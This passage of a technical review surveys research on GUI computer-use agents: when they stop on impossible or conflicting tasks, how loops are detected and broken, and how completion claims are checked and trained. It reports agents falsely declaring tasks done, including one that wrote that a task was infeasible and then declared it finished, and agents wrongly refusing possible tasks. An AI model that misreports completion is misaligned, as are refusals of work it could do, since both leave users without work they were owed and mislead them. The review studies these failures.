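| OS-Atlas-Base-7B | 60% | 4% / 3% | 71% / 75% | 7% / 7% |

AgentCPM-GUI was the best model on tasks that could be completed and the worst at stopping. The rates for stopping and carrying on don't add up to 100% because a model could also choose a different type of action, so the share that failed to stop is higher than the rate in the "carried on" column.

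Some models never checked the instruction, while others noticed the conflict and acted anyway. In one longer run, Qwen3-VL-8B was told to open a square 1024 × 1024 pixel canvas in a drawing app. It noted that no option had this label but clicked "Square", which was 1920 × 1920.

Stopping isn't always clearly the best response, though. In one example, the instruction is to click the red Aqua Mail icon, but the icon is blue. Most people would probably click it anyway, so some of the low scores may reflect a strict standard.

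### What the study's method changed

The extra prompt told the model to check whether the instruction made sense and matched the screen, and to report failure if it didn't. This helped GPT-5 a great deal without lowering its accuracy on tasks that could be completed, but it barely affected AgentCPM-GUI and UI-Venus.

The study's full method, ConflictGuard, combines this prompt with steering, which changes the model's internal state while it runs. Let h be that state at one layer, written as a list of numbers. The researchers compared h across matched pairs of possible and conflicting instructions to find a direction d that separates the two kinds. They also compared h between replies that stop and replies that click to find a second direction v that points towards stopping.

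When the model is about to act, ConflictGuard measures how closely h points along d. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, it changes the state to

h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength of the push. Otherwise it leaves h alone. Each type of conflict has its own d, and either can trigger the push.

This requires access to the model's internals, so the researchers applied it to five open models. On average, it raised the share of conflicts on which the models stopped from 7% to 59%, and lowered their accuracy on possible tasks from 76% to 73%. The threshold was essential, because pushing UI-TARS-1.5-7B towards stopping on every input cut its accuracy on possible tasks from 77% to 29%.

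Longer runs were much harder. The researchers wrote 50 possible tasks and 50 in which the conflict appeared only after several steps, and tested Qwen3-VL-8B on them. It handled 2% of the conflicts correctly without help, 12% with the prompt and 36% with the full method. The published averages imply that its success on the possible tasks fell only slightly, from about 50% to 48%. A version of the model fine-tuned on single-step conflicts stopped on 89% of internal conflicts in the main test, but handled only 2% of conflicts correctly in the long runs. A good single-step score is therefore weak evidence that an agent will stop correctly in the middle of a real task.

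### OSWorld's impossible tasks

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes a special action, FAIL, for declaring a task infeasible, and gives agents credit for correctly predicting failure on impossible tasks. *AnyAct* (2026), which reuses 198 OSWorld tasks, 21 of them impossible, describes the rule as a score of 1 if the final action is FAIL and 0 otherwise. The agent's reason doesn't affect the score, so an agent that chooses FAIL because it is confused gets full credit, while one that explains the problem correctly and then chooses DONE gets none.

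About 8% of OSWorld's 361 tasks are impossible by design, usually because the app lacks a required feature, according to a review by the research group Epoch AI. An agent that immediately chose FAIL on every task would score about 8%. The models that Xie and colleagues tested in 2024 scored between 1% and 12%, so such an agent would have beaten some of them.

Current agents are far better overall, but they are still poor at reporting failure once they have started. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent based on Qwen3.7-Plus that fully solved 80% of the tasks. Before the agent acts, a separate read-only check inspects files and windows and searches the web. The check rejected 20 of the 27 impossible tasks and none of the 334 possible ones. With so few impossible tasks, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 87%.

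After the check, the agent never used its failure action in about 9,100 model calls, so it can't have scored on the seven impossible tasks that remained. In one failed run, it wrote "I should declare the task as infeasible" and then declared the task done.

Infeasibility labels can also be wrong. In *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), XLANG Lab, which maintains OSWorld, describes tasks it had wrongly marked as infeasible. One was to customise the background in the code editor VS Code, which an extension makes possible. Other cases are ambiguous. If a user asks to switch off Bluetooth on a computer where it is already unavailable, the agent could reasonably report either success or failure.

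A task that was once possible can also become impossible. Epoch AI points out that about 10% of OSWorld tasks depend on live websites. If a site removes the feature a task needs, an agent that correctly reports this would receive no credit.

*OS-MAP* (2025) left out OSWorld's infeasible tasks when it reused the benchmark, partly because of ambiguous descriptions. This makes scoring easier, but the remaining tasks can't test whether an agent stops when a task cannot be completed.

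### Giving up on a possible task

An agent that stops more readily will also give up on some tasks it could have done, like the one that wrongly told a user that Word had no option for custom margins. In this invented example, three agents attempt 80 possible and 20 impossible tasks:

| Agent | Impossible tasks correctly refused | Possible tasks completed | Possible tasks wrongly refused | All tasks handled correctly |
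|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuses | 20 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 20% |
| Never refuses | 0 of 20 | 60 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 60% |
| Refuses selectively | 15 of 20 | 58 of 80 | 3 of 80 | 73% |

An agent that refuses every task is useless, but it gets a perfect score on the impossible ones. Adding possible tasks doesn't fully solve this problem if the benchmark averages scores across all tasks. Almost half of the instructions in the conflict study were impossible, so an agent that always reported failure would have scored 48.5% overall, while none of the ten unmodified models scored above 46.2%.

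*MEGA-GUI* (2025) shows the trade-off with two prompts that asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge whether single instructions were feasible. With one prompt, the model caught 78.0% of the infeasible instructions. With the other, it caught only 68.5% but had the lowest rate of false refusals, at 3.3% of 510 feasible instructions.

Even 3.3% can be too high if an agent repeats the check at every step. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false refusal in a ten-step task is

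1 − 0.967¹⁰ ≈ 29%.

The conflict study doesn't report false refusals separately, so the three-point loss on possible tasks could come from false refusals or wrong clicks. One example it presents as a success looks like a false refusal. UI-Venus had to click a "Returns Accepted" filter behind a pop-up. With ConflictGuard, it reasoned that it could close the pop-up with "Cancel" and continue, but then reported that it couldn't click the filter.

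### Asking the user

For some problems, an agent should ask the user a question instead of refusing the task. *VeriOS* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained an agent to ask when information is missing, when several choices are valid, when an action is sensitive, or when something is wrong with the device or app, and to act alone in normal situations. Its dataset has 622 screenshots, about 60% of which show one of these problems, with the users' answers written in advance.

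When information was missing, the best version of the agent chose the correct action 73% of the time, compared with at most 21% for the 13 existing agents. On normal screens it was right 70% of the time, close to the best existing agent's 72%.

The agent must act once the user has answered, which prevents an endless loop of questions but could force a bad action if the answer doesn't make clear what to do. An evaluator who allows questions should count unnecessary ones separately, since an agent that asks about every click leaves most of the work to the user.

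### Why repetition doesn't prove that a task is impossible

When an agent repeats an action that achieves nothing, its current approach isn't working, but another might work. In the sleep timer example, the agent only had to turn on a switch.

Loops are also common on possible tasks. About half of the GraceBench runs contained one, even though every task had a known route to the goal. Suppose an agent loops in half of its runs on possible tasks and in every run on impossible ones. If 8% of the tasks are impossible, as in OSWorld, the share of looping runs that involve an impossible task is

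0.08 / (0.08 + 0.92 × 0.5) ≈ 15%.

Treating every loop as proof of impossibility would thus be wrong about 85% of the time.

Kumar and colleagues found a similar problem with an alarm that combines several signs of trouble, including repeated changes of approach. Stopping every run when the alarm went off would have lowered the share of fully solved tasks from 80% to 72%. When they reran 70 failed tasks with a stronger model writing the plan, 23 succeeded.

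To call a task impossible, an agent needs evidence about the task itself, such as documentation stating that the app lacks the feature. Without it, a stuck agent can honestly say that it found no way to finish, but not that no way exists. OSWorld's FAIL action doesn't distinguish these two claims, but an evaluator can by reading the agent's explanation.

### Mixing possible and impossible tasks

The best comparison uses pairs of tasks that differ only in whether the agent can complete them. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) created such pairs for agents that call software tools instead of using a screen. The researchers had three models solve ordinary tasks, identified the tools that all of the successful runs had used, and removed those tools. People checked 283 of the 1,036 resulting tasks and confirmed that 95% of those checked were impossible. In most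 of the exceptions that the paper explains, another tool could do the same job. A GUI evaluator who hides a menu item faces the same risk, because a keyboard shortcut may still work.

Two error rates are needed:

false continue rate = impossible tasks without a failure report / all impossible tasks

false stop rate = possible tasks with a failure report / all possible tasks

The selective agent in the table above has a false continue rate of 25% and a false stop rate of about 4%. The success rate on possible tasks should be reported with these two rates, because an agent can fail a possible task without giving up.

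Cheng and colleagues found false continue rates from 23.5% for GPT-5.5 to 73.9% for Qwen3.5-9B. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest success rate, 60% compared with 51% for GPT-5.5, but it continued on 55% of the impossible tasks. Having a separate model plan the task first lowered the false continue rate to between 3% and 20%. But they tested these pairs of models only on impossible tasks, so the planners might also refuse more of the possible tasks.

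They also combined both kinds of task into one score. If q is the share of impossible tasks, S the success rate on possible tasks and C the false continue rate, the score is

(1 − q)S + q(1 − C).

An agent that always refuses has S = 0 and C = 0, so it scores q. In their version of τ-bench, a set of retail and airline tasks, 107 of 272 tasks were impossible, so always refusing would have scored 39.3%, more than any of the nine models achieved on its own.

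A combined score is therefore useful only if q is close to the share of impossible requests in real use. That share may be small, but an evaluator still needs enough impossible tasks to measure C accurately. With 100 impossible tasks instead of OSWorld's 27, the margin of error would shrink by almost half. The evaluator can test with a higher share of impossible tasks than users would send, then use a realistic q in the formula.

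Another safeguard is to score tasks in pairs, each with a possible and an impossible version. A pair counts only if the agent completes the possible version and reports failure on the impossible one, so an agent that always refuses and an agent that never refuses both score zero. In some pairs, the obstacle should appear only after several steps. People should try to complete every supposedly impossible task before the test begins.

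## Detecting and breaking loops while the agent works

A loop doesn't prove that a task is impossible, so a harness that detects one can redirect the agent instead of ending the run. This saves steps and sometimes lets the agent complete the task. But live detection happens before the outcome of the run is known, and a false alarm interrupts an agent that was making progress.

### How VLAA-GUI responds to a loop

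Han and colleagues designed their desktop agent, VLAA-GUI, to check for loops after every action. Let a_t be the action at step t and o_t the screen before it, and let ≈ mean "looks the same as". The agent uses two counters:

n_a = number of steps i in {t−1, t} where a_i = a_t and o_{i+1} ≈ o_i

n_o = number of steps i in {t−2, t−1, t} where o_i ≈ o_t

The thresholds are 2 for n_a and 3 for n_o, so every step in the window has to match. After each action, a separate model call also reviews the recent run.

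| What triggers the response | What the agent must do next |
|---|---|
| n_a = 2: the same action has left the screen unchanged twice in a row | Interact in another way, for example through a menu instead of a keyboard shortcut |
| n_o = 3: the same screen has appeared three times in a row without progress | Change the overall plan, for example edit the file with a program instead of searching the menus |
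| The reviewing model returns "switch" | Choose something other than the repeated action, which is now on a blacklist |

In the sleep timer run, the first counter would reach its threshold after the second useless tap on "30 minutes", if the comparison ignored the changing advert. The agent later enters and leaves the timer page repeatedly. Only the reviewing model could detect this loop, because the same screen never appears three times in a row and so neither counter would reach its threshold.

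The reviewing model reports what changed on the screen, whether the agent is repeating itself and whether the task still looks feasible. It is instructed not to suggest a specific action, so the agent still has to find an alternative. If the agent can't find one, it can query a search tool for a short tutorial on the app.

The first two levels may be less automatic than the formulas suggest. The paper shows them as rules in the agent's prompt, so the model apparently has to detect the repetition itself. The rules also allow the agent to report failure only when it has evidence, apart from being stuck, that the task is infeasible.

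### The check on claims of completion

VLAA-GUI also checks whether the task is done. At the start, the model writes one to three success conditions that it can verify on the screen, such as a new file appearing in a folder. It reviews them at every step and may declare completion only when it has evidence for all of them and the screen has stopped changing.

A separate call to the same model then judges the claim that the task is finished. This judge receives the original instruction, the current screenshot and the recent steps, and either accepts the claim or explains what is missing. Its prompt instructs it to err toward rejecting finished work rather than accepting unfinished work. The harness overrides an acceptance if the judge also lists missing steps or uses a phrase such as "not sure".

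In the slide-number task described earlier, this check rejected the agent's first two claims. After the first rejection, the agent found a second master slide and turned the number red, but it still did not save the file. The judge accepted the third claim, which the agent made after saving the file.

### What the loop breaker achieved

Han and colleagues removed the loop breaker and compared the results on 361 OSWorld tasks with a limit of 100 steps.

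| | Gemini 3 Flash, without | Gemini 3 Flash, with | Sonnet 4.6, without | Sonnet 4.6, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs that contained a loop | 20.7% | 16.2% | 12.1% | 9.1% |
| Steps wasted in loops, all runs | 4.9% | 2.8% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| Success rate | 66.95% | 68.77% | 71.63% | 71.67% |

With Gemini 3 Flash, the number of failed runs with a loop fell from about 25 to 19. The effect on the success rate depended on the model and the step limit. The next table shows the change, in percentage points, from adding each component to the rest of the system.

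| | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop breaker, Gemini 3 Flash | −6.15 | +4.24 | +1.82 |
| Loop breaker, Sonnet 4.6 | +1.43 | +1.44 | +0.04 |
| Completion check, Gemini 3 Flash | −11.3 | −2.9 | +1.4 |
| Completion check, Sonnet 4.6 | +2.5 | +2.6 | +2.9 |

The gain of 4.24 points is about 15 tasks. The paper reports no repeated runs for these comparisons, but Lee and Choi ran other agents several times on the same tasks and found standard deviations of 0.7 to 2.2 points. The gains of less than 2 points could therefore easily be due to chance, while the larger changes with Gemini 3 Flash are more likely to be real.

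The loop breaker seems to have helped more on Windows. On the 154 tasks of WindowsAgentArena, removing it lowered Gemini 3 Flash's success rate by 7.8 points with a 50-step limit and by 5.2 points with a 100-step limit. When Han and colleagues added it to another agent, CoAct-1, on 60 OSWorld tasks, the score rose by only 0.93 points, less than one task.

False completion was a much bigger problem than looping. Even with the completion check, over 86% of each model's failed runs included a false completion. Gemini 3 Flash had 100 such runs with the check and 102 without it. If the harness had made every failed run that contained a loop succeed, the success rate would have risen by only about 5 percentage points.

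The judge probably misses so many false claims because it is the same model as the agent and works from the same screens. A document can look correct on screen while the saved file is wrong, and OSWorld's scripts often check the file.

### Why phone runs show more loops

In GraceBench, about 65% of failed runs contained a loop, roughly three times the rate for Gemini 3 Flash without the loop breaker. Loop incidence and loop burden together suggest that GraceBench's agents spent around 30% of all their steps in loops, compared with 4.9% for Gemini 3 Flash.

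The two definitions of a loop differ. GraceBench places each step on a map of the app, so it can detect alternating screens and ignore adverts. Han and colleagues don't state the exact rule behind their loop rates. In the sleep timer run, the share of steps counted as loops was 7% under one rule and 50% under another, so the difference in definitions could explain much of the gap in wasted steps.

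The difference in step limits, 15 in GraceBench and 100 on OSWorld, matters less than it seems. VLAA-GUI averaged only about 20 actions on a sample of 60 tasks, so most of its runs ended long before the 100-step limit. A higher limit also gives an agent more chances to loop, which should have made loops more common on OSWorld.

An agent's options for escaping a loop depend on the platform. Zhang and colleagues' phone agents could only click, swipe, type, press Enter, go back, wait or declare the task complete. VLAA-GUI can bypass a menu it can't get to work by having a coding model edit the file directly.

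The models and settings differed too. GraceBench included several small or weak models and ran all of them at temperature 0, where an agent is most likely to repeat itself. VLAA-GUI's agent ran at temperature 1. Even without the loop breaker, the agent's completion-check rules included an instruction not to immediately repeat an action that had no visible effect.

Lee and Choi's tests suggest that the model and harness matter more than the platform. They used the same desktop tasks as Han and colleagues, but with small open models and a simple harness. Two of their three models repeated the previous action in about 30% of steps. The larger of these two reached the 50-step limit in about 135 of 361 runs. To isolate the platform's effect, an evaluator would have to run the same model and harness on both platforms and apply the same rule to the recordings.

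### CANDID: choosing among alternative actions

A written warning helps only if the model can act on it. Lee and Choi gave Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, an open model that can run on a single server, warnings modelled on VLAA-GUI's. After a warning, it repeated exactly the same action in 61.5% of cases. When a verifier rejected its claim that the task was complete, it repeated the claim in 73.4% of cases.

Their own method, CANDID, uses the fact that a model often proposes something different when asked again. Before the harness carries out an action, CANDID works as follows:

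1. A rule compares the proposed action with the last five and flags it if it would be the third similar one. The rule also looks for repeating cycles of two to four actions.
2. The same local model decides whether the agent is really stuck, without seeing what the rule found.
3. If it is, the model generates four possible next actions from the current screen.
4. The harness removes invalid actions, duplicates, claims of completion and anything that would continue the loop.
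5. If several actions remain, the model picks one. If none remain, the harness carries out the original action.

The four actions were all different in 47.7% of cases and all identical in 8.4%. In 84% of cases, all four were the same type of action, so they differed mostly in details such as where to click.

Similarly, when the model marks the task as done, CANDID's harness queries it four more times and accepts the claim only if every valid reply agrees.

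Lee and Choi first measured how each model behaved, then used only the parts that seemed likely to help it. The success rates below are averages over five sets of OSWorld runs.

| Model | Parts used | 50 steps, without → with | 100 steps, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | Loop recovery and completion check | 35.3% → 38.8% | 35.4% → 39.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Loop recovery | 32.8% → 34.8% | 33.4% → 35.4% |
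| OpenCUA-7B | Completion check | 27.2% → 31.1% | 26.1% → 30.6% |

Loop recovery alone added about 2 points, while the largest gain came from a model that used only the completion check. False completion therefore seems to be at least as big a problem for small models as looping.

With Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B and a limit of 50 steps, the written loop warnings raised the success rate from 35.3% to 37.0%, while CANDID reached 38.8%. Adding the VLAA-GUI-style verifier to the warnings lowered the rate to 35.8%. The warnings and verifier were simplified versions of VLAA-GUI's components, so the comparison doesn't show how the full system would perform with this model.

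CANDID also changed how the remaining runs failed. With the same model and limit, the average number of runs that reached the limit fell from 135 to 117, but false completions rose from 97 to 105. A benchmark that penalised only failure to exit would show the improvement but not the increase in false completions.

The completion check had the opposite effect on OpenCUA-7B. With a 100-step limit, false completions fell from 241 to 172, but the number of runs that reached the limit rose from 19 to 65.

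Asking the same model several times is still a weak test of whether a task is complete. In a separate analysis of Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, this check rejected completion claims in only 36 of 137 failed tasks. The VLAA-GUI-style verifier did worse, rejecting them in 17 of 112.

### False alarms

A live detector can turn a successful run into a failure, so it needs to raise fewer false alarms than a rule for searching old recordings. CANDID lost almost all its benefit at a threshold of two similar actions, where Qwen3-VL-8B's success rate was 33.0% instead of 34.8%. Han and colleagues tested only their own threshold.

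One of CANDID's published examples may be a false alarm. The agent was installing Miniconda and kept pressing Enter to page through the licence. CANDID flagged the agent as stuck and typed "n" instead. Pressing Enter is the normal way to reach the end of that licence, and answering "no" there cancels the installation. The example doesn't show whether the task succeeded.

Repeating an action can also be the right response to a fault. In *AndroidReality*, Liu, Da and colleagues (2026) deliberately delayed or dropped the actions of eight phone agents. These faults generally reduced success less than changes to the screen layout did, because the agents tried again. If a phone drops each tap independently with probability q, the chance that n taps in a row all fail is qⁿ. With q = 10%, a detector that flags a loop after two failed taps in a row would raise a false alarm after 1% of first taps,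 and a threshold of three would reduce that to 0.1%. The higher threshold lets every real loop run one step longer.

*Coati* (Ying, Shi et al., 2026) describes a phone agent with two safeguards against false alarms. First, when the agent checks simple actions, it treats even a small change on or beside the target, such as a switch moving or a counter going up, as evidence that the action worked. Second, when a task legitimately requires repeating an action for every item in a list, the model plans the action once, and the harness carries it out item by item and records its progress.

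A detector that is accurate at each step can still raise many false alarms over a whole run. In *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, Wei, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to recognise stuck agents. It had a precision of 91% and a recall of 92%, which implies that it flagged about 5% of healthy steps. If those errors were independent, a run with 20 healthy steps would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The detector's real accuracy may be lower, because another model labelled the test steps and those it labelled inconsistently were left out.

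The harm from a false alarm depends on how the system responds. In Wei and colleagues' system, a stronger model takes over, which costs money but should rarely harm the task. A harness that blocks the right action can cause the task to fail, and ending the run because of a false alarm always does.

An evaluator can estimate the damage from false alarms by first having the detector record alarms without acting on them. The share of alarms after which the agent makes progress by repeating the same action is a reasonable estimate of the false-alarm rate.

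### The cost in calls and steps

On 60 OSWorld tasks, adding the loop breaker to the basic version of VLAA-GUI raised model calls per action from 1.7 to at least 2.9, because a model reviews the run with each action. The cost per task rose from at least $0.14 to at least $0.32.

CANDID calls the model only after its rule raises an alarm, but its loop recovery still ran in 26.6% of steps with Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B. The recovery changed the action in 57% of those cases. Overall, CANDID used 19% more prompt tokens and took 10% more time per task. A detector can also work without calling a model. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026), a study of coding agents, describes one that looks for patterns such as the same command failing repeatedly with the same result.

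Recovery and checking also use steps, which probably explains why both of VLAA-GUI's components hurt Gemini 3 Flash's performance when the limit was 15 steps. Trying a different approach takes several actions, and a slow agent may then have too few left to finish.

With a limit of 50 steps, the value of Gemini 3 Flash's completion check depends on the scoring rule. The check reduced false completions from 97 to 72, but it also cost about 10 successes. About 35 more runs therefore failed in another way, presumably mostly by running out of steps. If a cut-off costs n points and a false completion f, the check changes the total score by about

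25f − 10 − 35n.

With no penalties, the check lowers the score by 10 points. With n = 0.5 and no penalty for false completion (f = 0), it lowers the score by 27.5. It improves the score only if f is above about 1.1, which corresponds to requiring the agent to be at least 52% sure before it declares completion.

The agent built by Ying and colleagues reports completions it can't confirm as "unverified". Its checks reduced false claims by about a third at a similar success rate. A benchmark needs a separate category for these endings, because an unverified result is neither a claim of success nor a report of failure.

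### Whether the model or the harness broke the loop

Some models get out of loops without help. *MobileWeave* (2026) shows five phone runs in which its model repeated an action two to six times, then recognised that it was making no progress, tried something else and finished the task. If the harness intervenes, the same recovery may not show that the model can get out of a loop by itself.

| System | What happens when the agent is stuck | Who finds the way out |
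|---|---|---|
| *MobileWeave* | The harness does nothing | The tested model alone |
| VLAA-GUI | The agent receives an order to change its approach | The tested model, after a warning |
| CANDID | The harness blocks actions that continue the loop | The tested model, from a filtered list |
| Wei and colleagues | A stronger model takes over | Another model |

In the last case, the success rate alone can be misleading. EvoCUA-8B, a small model, completed 43.3% of OSWorld tasks by itself. With Kimi K2.5 taking over when the monitors detected trouble, the pair completed 58.2%, close to the 60.1% that Kimi K2.5 completed by itself. Kimi K2.5 carried out about 40% of the pair's steps, so we can infer little from the higher score about whether EvoCUA-8B can escape a loop.

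A better harness can raise an agent's score substantially. *GUI-HARVEST* (2026) kept several models unchanged and automatically improved the software around them, including how it handles verification, recovery and stopping. On WindowsAgentArena, this raised Qwen3-VL-32B's score by 6.47 points and GPT-5's by 13.87. Someone who chose GPT-5 for its improved score but used it with a different harness might get a much weaker agent.

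Like an early cut-off, an active loop breaker shortens loops, so a low loop burden may only reflect the breaker's threshold. Benchmark developers should therefore publish the detector's rules, the number of alarms, how often the harness changed or blocked an action, and the share of steps that another model carried out. They should also run the same tasks with the loop breaker turned off.

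## Training agents to leave loops and to stop

A loop breaker helps only in the harness that contains it. A model trained to leave loops can do so in any harness, but the recorded runs that developers usually train on contain few loops.

### What clean demonstrations leave out

GUI training often starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the actions in recorded runs. Each step becomes one example. Its input x is the instruction, the current screenshot and the history, and its target a is the action that came next. Training minimises

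loss = − average of log π(a | x),

where π(a | x) is the probability the model gives to the recorded action.

If developers keep only smooth, successful runs, no training example has a failed action in its history, so none shows what to do after one. In the sleep timer task, a clean recording shows someone turning on the switch and then tapping "30 minutes". It doesn't show someone tapping "30 minutes" with no effect and then deciding to look for a switch. An agent that misses the switch once therefore faces a situation its training didn't cover.

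*MobileWeave* presents a method for generating phone tasks and training agents on them. It fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on 1,332 successful runs by a larger model, after removing any run with three identical actions in a row on an unchanged screen. The fine-tuned model still looped this way in about 95 of 256 runs on MobileGym. The paper attributes this to the lack of recovery examples in the training data. That is plausible, but the paper doesn't report how often the model looped before fine-tuning, so we can't tell whether the filtered data made looping worse or just failed to fix it.

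Recordings of people correcting their own mistakes don't fully cover the errors that agents make. Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, compared about 1,500 runs by 12 desktop agents with three training datasets, two of them recorded from people. The errors in the datasets were mostly simple slips that were obvious at once, such as a missed click. The agents' errors more often involved planning or misjudged progress, and some became noticeable only several steps later.

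### Recovery examples from the agent's own loops

The *MobileWeave* researchers therefore collected examples from places where their own model got stuck:

1. The fine-tuned model attempts 866 tasks for which the larger model had produced no usable run. It gets eight attempts at each, with up to 40 steps per attempt.
2. A detector watches for an action, or a short cycle of actions, that repeats while the screen stays the same.
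3. When it finds a loop, GPT-6.1 Sol takes over for one step. Its prompt tells it to identify the mistaken assumption and make a different move.
4. The fine-tuned model then continues. GPT-6.1 Sol can step in up to three times per run.
5. The researchers keep one run per task, and only if it needed help and passed the completion check.

The model is trained on GPT-6.1 Sol's corrections and on its own later steps outside loops. The failed actions remain in the history as context, but the model is not trained to reproduce them.

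The detector crops out the status bar and compares both the whole screen and 288 small blocks of it. Comparing the blocks keeps a change as small as a moving switch from being lost in the average.

This produced only 108 runs with 1,196 usable steps. At most 324 of these can be corrections by GPT-6.1 Sol, so at least 872 are ordinary steps that the model took after it got help. The researchers mixed the recovery steps with three times as many original steps and trained the model a little longer.

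| Benchmark | Success rate, before → after | Runs with a loop, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| MobileGym, 256 tasks | 40.8% → 44.3% | 95.3 → 75.0 |
| AndroidWorld, 116 tasks | 53.4% → 56.0% | 12.0 → 6.7 |
| AndroidLab, 138 tasks | 59.2% → 64.5% | 15.0 → 10.3 |

The figures are averages over three passes through each benchmark. All the recovery examples came from MobileGym's simulated apps, so the drop in loops on the other two benchmarks suggests that the skill transfers to unfamiliar apps. The gain in success on AndroidWorld is about three tasks, which could be due to chance.

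This before-and-after comparison is a controlled ablation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the recovery steps, because the second model also had more training, on harder tasks, with help from a stronger model. On AndroidLab, it completed about seven more tasks per pass but looped in only about five fewer runs, so some of the gain must have come from loops that the model escaped or from better decisions elsewhere. A fairer control would be a model given the same amount of extra training on ordinary steps from the same tasks.

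In each of the five published recoveries, the trained model named the failed action in its written reasoning and proposed a different one just before it escaped the loop, as GPT-6.1 Sol's prompt had required. In one, it pressed "Submit order" in a railway app five times, then noticed that it hadn't selected a passenger. In another, it scrolled five times in search of a submit button, then closed the keyboard that might be covering it. In a reading app, it swiped across the text for six steps, then dragged the progress bar instead. These are selected successes, so they don't show how often the model escapes.

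### Recovering from errors that surface later

A loop on an unchanged screen is fairly easy to detect. Bu and colleagues also wanted agents to recover from less obvious mistakes, and built GUI-RobustEval to test this. It restores a desktop to its starting state, replays a recorded run up to and including a mistake, and then continues the replay for zero, one, three or five more steps. The tested agent then takes over, with the replayed steps in its history. The test has 1,216 cases and measures whether the agent detects the mistake and whether it still completes the task.

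Recovering from a mistake takes more than detecting it. GPT-5.1 detected about 34% of the mistakes whether it worked alone or had a smaller model, Jedi-7B, locate its click targets. But immediately after a mistake, it completed 23% of the tasks alone and 56% with Jedi-7B.

Failure to stop was the hardest error to recover from. When the original agent had not detected that its task was complete or impossible, the agents that took over succeeded only 11% of the time on average, compared with 43% after an action that changed nothing. The 11% is imprecise because it rests on 13 recorded runs, but it fits the other evidence that agents judge completion poorly.

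To create training data, Bu and colleagues had three agents attempt 20,000 desktop tasks. Each agent first made four attempts at a task. Over 32 rounds, the method then branched off from both successful and failed attempts, where it had them. On the successful side, it chose the screen with the highest score

f = (1 − r) + c √(ln(V₀ + 1) / (V + 1)).

Here r is the share of the agent's proposed actions that a second model judged correct. V and V₀ are the numbers of times the method had already branched from this screen and from the one before it, and c is a constant. The first term favours screens where the agent is likely to go wrong, and the second directs the search toward less explored ones.

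For each failed attempt, a model compared it with neighbouring attempts, located the mistake and wrote advice. An agent then continued from the point of the mistake. As in *MobileWeave*, wrong steps could appear in the history but were not training targets.

Bu and colleagues then trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on four mixtures of 100,000 steps each:

| Training data | Noticed the mistake | Completed the task after a mistake | Success on OSWorld |
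|---|---|---|---|
| Human steps, no recovery | 15.6% | 10.4% | 15.3% |
| Human steps, 10% human recovery | 17.2% | 11.5% | 16.1% |
| Human steps, 10% agent recovery | 26.6% | 19.5% | 18.8% |
| Agent steps, 10% agent recovery | 32.1% | 22.1% | 21.4% |

Replacing only the human recovery steps with agent ones raised the recovery rate from 11.5% to 19.5%. This is the best-controlled evidence for recovery training, because the model and the amount of data stayed the same. Part of the gain may come from the reasoning that accompanied the agent steps, since other models had helped to write it.

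Too many recovery examples lowered success on OSWorld, which peaked when they made up 10% of the training data. At 30%, success fell to 14.8%, lower than with none. Bu and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to second-guess itself needlessly. Even their final model sometimes wasted steps this way. In *MobileWeave*, recovery steps made up only about 2% of all training examples.

### WebGym's repetition penalty

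In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, including those in which it loops. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) gives this as a reason for adding reinforcement learning after supervised training, which doesn't explicitly suppress recurring errors.

In *WebGym*, Bai, Taymanov and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-VL-8B on web tasks. A run earned a reward of 1 if it met all the task's criteria and 0 otherwise. Training raised the probability of every action in successful runs and ignored failed runs. If an agent clicked a dead button four times before finding the right one and completing the task, training would have reinforced the four useless clicks too.

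To avoid this, Bai and colleagues excluded any step after which the screenshot was identical. Let R be the reward for the run. Let m_t be 0 if the screenshot didn't change after step t, and 1 if it did. Training then maximises the average of

R × Σ m_t log π(a_t | x_t).

This "repetition penalty" only withholds credit from useless actions, whereas a true penalty would make them less probable. The rule also withholds credit from the first useless click and from a necessary wait while a page loads.

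The rule needs an exception for exits. A WebGym agent ends its run by giving an answer, which doesn't change the page, and the paper's notation sets the final screenshot equal to the previous one. Applied literally, the rule would remove every exit from the training data. The code presumably handles this, but anyone who copies the rule should check that exits are kept.

Ordinary reinforcement learning substantially reduced repeated actions but didn't eliminate them. Bai and colleagues plot the share of unchanged screenshots and the average run length with and without the penalty, but don't state the values. The supplement to *WebGym* (2026) gives success rates on 1,167 tasks from websites not in the training data. The model's success rate started at 26.2% and peaked at 33.0% without the penalty and 34.5% with it.

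This is also a controlled ablation, but the difference is only about 18 tasks. Bai and colleagues trained the model twice with the penalty and apparently only once without it, so chance could explain the gap. Their example of a model that stops repeating itself and finds a product code is a selected case. It also compares the fully trained model with the untrained one, so it doesn't isolate the penalty's effect.

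Lowering the step limit during training helped more. Reducing it from 15, 30 and 45 steps to 10, 20 and 30 for easy, medium and hard tasks raised peak success from 38.2% to 42.9%. Bai and colleagues suggest that this favoured runs that made progress early over ones that succeeded only after many unproductive steps. It presumably also favoured agents that gave their answer promptly.

Qwen-UI-Agent's training penalizes actions that repeat earlier ones, using a visual judge to distinguish loops from useful exploration. The agent's high benchmark scores reflect the whole system, so they don't show how much this penalty helped.

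### Rewards for a correct exit

None of these methods directly teaches an agent when to stop. MobiAgent's reward did, by accepting "done" only on the last screen of a recording. *MobileGUI-RL* (2025) extends the idea to live runs. Agents that rarely earn a reward often learn to give up on difficult tasks, so its reward deducts points when an agent ends an unfinished task. The deduction shrinks linearly as the run gets longer. With a maximum deduction of D and a step limit of S, a simple version would be

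deduction at step t = D × (1 − t/S).

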